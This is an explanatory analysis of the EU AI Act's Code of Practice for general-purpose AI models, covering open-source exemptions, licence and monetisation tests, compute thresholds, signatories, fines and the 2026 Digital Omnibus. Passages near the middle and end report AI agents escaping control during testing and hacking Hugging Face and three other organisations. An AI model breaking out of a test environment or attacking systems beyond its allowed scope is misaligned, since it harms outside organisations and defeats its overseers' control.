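In the first draft, the drafters called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for instance by the AI Office or other third parties. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* noted that the Act did not yet provide for such external audits. The drafters kept the requirement in the final version of the chapter, with two exceptions.

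The first is for a provider that cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The provider may go ahead without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This prevents a shortage of evaluators from keeping a small company off the market.

The second exception is for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The provider compares its model with a reference model that was on the market before the chapter was published or has already gone through the full assessment. The provider must show that its model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and that it foresees no materially different way for the model to cause harm. It then needs no external evaluation for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk the provider has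 identified, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report.

This could help a small developer that is some way behind the leaders, but only if the developer knows enough about the reference model. The chapter assumes that a provider knows enough about its own models, and about others if it has the weights and everything else needed for a full assessment. A newcomer has no earlier models of its own and cannot inspect a rival's closed model. Its best option may be a well-documented open-weight model, so open releases can reduce the work for other developers.

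### Why open release earns no exemption

Open-source models received relief from the documentation duties because they are transparent, but transparency does not show that a model is safe. The final chapter treats how a provider releases a model, and how easily others can remove its safeguards, as possible sources of systemic risk.

Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer withdraw the model if a problem emerges, and anyone can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. The chapter therefore requires safeguards robust enough for the provider's release strategy, and gives withholding the weights at first as one option. This means an open developer has to do most of the work before release.

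Hugging Face reasonably countered that transparent models allow outside researchers to study these risks. This supports giving open developers credit for the access they provide, but it does not remove the danger of misuse. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* acknowledged that some commitments might need adapting for freely released weights, and the drafters made several such changes. They dropped a duty to monitor models after retirement, partly because it was hard to apply to open-weight models. In the final chapter, publishing the weights can count as giving outside evaluators access, and the duty to protect a model against theft ends when its weights become public.

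That security duty also does not apply to any model less capable than at least one model with downloadable weights. As open models improve, more closed developers, including small ones, benefit from this exception.

### The arguments against later evidence

Later evidence only partly tests the estimate of 5 to 15 companies. Epoch AI's count of 25 models above the threshold by February 2025 does not contradict it, because one company can have several models. But the amended Act of 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, although the chairs had warned that this would soon capture more than the frontier. As computing becomes cheaper, more companies are likely to exceed the threshold, and the law does not limit their number to 15.

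Hugging Face was right that open models would stay close to the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that in early December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

These two models are weaker support for its claim about small teams. Amazon is one of the world's largest companies, and Moonshot AI, the start-up that develops Kimi, is backed by the technology group Alibaba. Moonshot shows that a much younger company can come close to the leaders, but its position is very different from a volunteer project's. The companies whose release of weights most exposes them to the chapter appear to be large or well funded.

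Many small teams build on a larger model through distillation, training a new model to imitate the larger one's outputs. The Commission does not count the computing used to train the parent model towards the distilled model's total. A team that distils a frontier model will therefore usually stay far below 10^25 operations, and outside the chapter unless the Commission designates its model. This answers much of Hugging Face's concern about teams that build on open models. But a distilled model may have some of its parent's dangerous capabilities even though its developer has no systemic-risk duties.

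The evidence on cyber offence supports the decision not to exempt open models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) measured this gap with closed models in October. Attackers can therefore expect to download models with roughly the hacking ability of today's best closed models within about half a year.

Loss of control is also harder to dismiss as science fiction than it was in 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's platform during a cybersecurity evaluation, as METR described in an investigation published in August. But a single incident does not give small developers the agreed measurement methods they lacked. It also provides little evidence about weapons or manipulation, where Hugging Face's demand for better evidence before a duty is imposed remains reasonable.

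## Who is exempt, who signed and what has been enforced since July 2025

The European Commission set out detailed tests for the open-source exemption in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a small developer without lawyers has good reason to treat them as binding.

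### Which licences qualify

A qualifying licence lets anyone access, use and modify the model, and distribute the original or a modified version. Access means that anyone can obtain the model without paying, although the developer may verify users for security reasons if it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. Freedom of use means that the developer will not use its intellectual property rights to restrict what people do with the model. The licence may still require users to credit the developer and to release derivatives under the same or comparable terms.

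A licence that lacks even one of these freedoms does not qualify for the exemption. The Commission gives examples of disqualifying terms, including those that restrict use to non-commercial or research purposes, ban redistribution, require an extra licence above a certain number of users, or require separate commercial licences for particular uses. Meta's ban on using Llama models to train other AI systems, which the Open Source Initiative had complained about, would probably be disqualifying too, because it restricts use for reasons unrelated to attribution or safety.

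The Commission accepts open-source licences that forbid applications posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided that the terms are proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. The Open Source Definition, which most of the software world uses, requires a licence to allow use in every field, so a model can now be open source under the AI Act without meeting that definition. The Commission's position is also hard to reconcile with another paragraph of its guidelines, which allows no restrictions beyond attribution and comparable terms for derivatives.

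The allowance benefits developers, who can add a safety clause without losing the exemption but do not have to. It also places some burden on their users, who must check what each licence forbids. A small developer that writes its own clause has to judge whether the Commission would find it proportionate. It can avoid this problem by choosing a standard licence such as Apache 2.0, which has no such clause.

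### Money and public information

The exemption also depends on how the developer earns money. The Commission counts it as monetisation if a developer:

- offers the model free to academics but charges commercial users
- makes users buy support, training or maintenance to get access
- hosts the model only on its own platform, and charges for access or shows paid advertisements there
- collects personal data as a condition of access, unless it needs the data only for security and makes no commercial gain from it

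A developer may sell optional services alongside a free model, including premium versions with extra features. A start-up can therefore give away its weights and charge for support, but it loses the exemption if it charges large customers for the model itself.

The only allowance for size in these tests is that the Commission disregards monetisation in transactions between microenterprises, which EU law defines as firms with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million. This is narrow, because a five-person developer loses the benefit as soon as it sells to a company with fifteen employees.

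The guidelines also list the minimum the developer must publish about the model's use: the types of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into an AI system. So exempt developers still have to write some documentation, though a careful developer would probably publish most of it anyway.

### A worked example

Suppose a small non-profit trains a language model with 7 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that such models process. A common estimate allows six operations per parameter for each token:

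6 × 7×10^9 × 4×10^12 ≈ 1.7×10^23 operations

The model's training compute exceeds the rough threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations for a general-purpose AI model, but is only about one-sixtieth of the 10^25 at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If the non-profit had trained the model on fewer than about 2.4 trillion tokens, it would have been below both thresholds.

It is less clear whether the non-profit counts as a provider at all. The Act covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge, and the European Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market. But the Commission also says it raised the lower threshold after its consultation because some of its smaller reference models came from non-commercial researchers, whom it considered unrepresentative of those the Act should cover. A non-profit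 that releases a model purely for research could reasonably argue that the rules don't apply to it, but it would have to make that argument itself.

If the non-profit is a provider, its duties depend on its model's licence. The first column applies only if the non-profit also meets the conditions on monetisation and public information.

| Duty | Apache licence | Non-commercial licence |
|---|---|---|
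| Technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Information for downstream providers | No | Yes |
| Authorised representative, if based outside the EU | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes |
| Systemic-risk duties | No | No |

A non-profit might well choose a non-commercial licence to stop companies from profiting from its work. It would then owe the same duties as a company selling a closed model, even if it were small. Switching to an Apache licence would remove at least half of those duties at no cost, unless it needed income from commercial licences. The objection is therefore weak for developers willing to give their models away on open terms, and stronger for small companies that have to sell theirs.

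Informal collaborations complained in 2023 that nobody in such a group could take on legal duties. The Commission partly addresses this by usually treating the coordinator as the provider, which makes it clearer who is responsible but does not reduce the work. Platforms benefit more, because the provider is the developer who uploads a model, not the company hosting the repository. Hugging Face therefore has no provider duties for the models that other people share on its site.

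### Companies that fine-tune the model

Many more companies adapt existing models than train their own, and start-up associations had asked for clarity on the legal position of companies that adapt them. The Commission considers a company that modifies someone else's model to be a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

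For the non-profit's model, the threshold of a third of the original training compute is about 5.6×10^22 operations, or enough to train the whole model on another 1.3 trillion tokens. A company that fine-tunes it on 1 billion tokens of its own documents would use about one four-thousandth of the original compute, far below the threshold. The Commission expects that few modifications currently reach it.

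If the company cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original required, it must use a third of 10^23 operations instead. For this model, that lowers the limit to about 800 billion tokens. A small developer can therefore give its users a higher limit by publishing its training figures.

A company that crosses the one-third threshold has to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. The burden is much heavier if the original model carries systemic risk, because the company then takes on the systemic-risk duties too. But most small firms could not afford a third of the computing behind such a model. The one-third rule, which does not come from the Code, largely removes the burden from small companies that build on other people's models.

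### Who signed

In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the Code. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, and also much smaller European companies. Two of the smaller companies are French and have a clear interest in openness: Pleias, a start-up that trains language models on openly licensed and public-domain text, and LINAGORA, an open-source software company. Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs also signed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

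Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Hugging Face and the other five organisations that signed the joint paper of 2023 are not on the list of signatories, although GitHub's owner, Microsoft, is. Their absence is weak evidence of an objection, since several of them do not mainly develop models. Of the developers of the two leading open-weight models, Amazon signed and Moonshot AI is not listed.

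The signatures of Pleias and LINAGORA show that some small, open developers consider the Code manageable, but not that complying is cheap. A firm may sign because its customers expect it to, and a developer who found the Code too expensive would not be on the list. The list also does not show how much work each signatory has taken on. A company whose models all qualify for the open-source exemption has little to do under the Transparency chapter and nothing under the Safety and Security chapter, so its signature mostly commits it to the copyright measures. Meta's refusal to sign is also weak evidence that the Code is burdensome, because Meta could easily afford to comply.

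Signatories get several benefits in return. The Commission concentrates on whether they follow the Code, and may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. The Commission said that in the first year the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code consistently, which gives small signatories regular contact with the regulator if they can spare someone to attend.

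A provider that does not sign must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with those in the Code. A small company that doesn't sign because the Code is too long may therefore still need to read it. The analysis is much shorter for an open-source developer that only has to explain its copyright policy and the summary of its training content. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

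### Evidence on costs

The European Commission promises signatories a lower administrative burden than they would face if they proved compliance in other ways, but gives no figures. Both sides of the dispute have argued largely without measurements. A sound estimate would need data on the staff hours and legal fees that small providers have spent on each duty, with the Act's requirements separated from what the Code adds. Published training summaries show that a developer completed the template, but not how long it took.

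In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council accepted that compliance with other parts of the Act had been "heavier than expected", and blamed delays to technical standards for high-risk AI systems and to national supervision. They also cited data showing that the duty to train staff in using AI was a particular burden on smaller enterprises. Neither finding concerns the duties of model providers, so neither is evidence about the Code.

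Developers sometimes withhold models from the EU, which could indicate that the rules are too expensive. In the best-known case, Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its multimodal Llama models there, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. This is a poor test of the Code because drafting had not yet started and Meta's main difficulty was with data protection law. A company of Meta's size can also use such a decision to pressure regulators, which a small developer cannot do.

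### What the Commission can enforce

The Commission could not enforce model providers' duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models through an interface or with access to the source code, and require a provider to change, restrict or withdraw a model. Companies that build on a model can also lodge a complaint against its provider, which gives small customers some leverage over large suppliers that withhold information.

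Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They do not have to retrain those models or make them unlearn data if this is impossible, if information about the training data no longer exists, or if finding it would be disproportionately hard. They must disclose and justify such gaps in the copyright policy and the training summary. This is a sensible concession to volunteer projects with poor records, although they still have to write both documents, even for models they no longer maintain.

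The AI Act's fines are harsh on small providers of general-purpose AI models. In the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 99, which covers prohibited practices and most duties for AI systems, caps fines for SMEs at a percentage of turnover or a fixed amount, whichever is lower. Article 101, which covers providers of general-purpose AI models, allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and has no separate limit for SMEs.

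A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000 for breaking the main rules for high-risk AI systems, but up to €15 million, 250 times as much, for breaking the rules for model providers. A non-profit model provider with no turnover would also face the €15 million maximum.

The Commission is unlikely to impose anything close to that on a small provider. It must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it must keep the fine proportionate. The Court of Justice can also reduce or cancel the fine. But a start-up with a cautious lawyer or investor will still look at the maximum. This is among the better arguments that the rules neglect small developers, but it applies to the Act rather than the Code, because the Code's drafters had no power over fines.

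### The first cases

The first public test of these powers involves two of the largest closed developers. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. One incident was the July break-in at Hugging Face. In the other, Anthropic's model Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

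The Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the incidents. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

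Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disputed whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. But people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment.

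Both companies had signed the Code, so signing does not protect a provider from scrutiny. The cases also don't support the fear that the Commission would begin with small or open developers. But they cover only four months of enforcement, and the Commission can ask small providers for information without announcing it.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, extended many of the Act's allowances for SMEs to small mid-caps. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a small mid-cap has fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Legislators wanted to avoid a sudden jump in obligations as companies grow.

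Small mid-caps can now use simplified technical documentation, run quality management systems suited to their size, and get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under an authority's supervision. Lower limits also apply to many of their fines under Article 99, but not to fines under Article 101. The documentation and quality management rules concern high-risk AI systems, although the law firm Orrick lists all these measures as relief for small mid-caps in general. The Omnibus also postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, but did not change the 2025 start date for model providers.

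ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) welcomed the amendments for addressing several of its members' concerns, which were about the duties for high-risk AI systems, not the duties of model providers.

Model providers gained some minor benefits. They may process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and they follow the required safeguards. A company that builds an AI system on its own model will generally deal with the AI Office for both, instead of with a national authority for the system. The AI Office may also set up an EU-level sandbox for such systems, with priority access for SMEs and small mid-caps.

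The four basic duties still apply after the Omnibus. A company with 300 employees and a closed model of the size in the worked example needs the same documentation, copyright policy and training summary as before.
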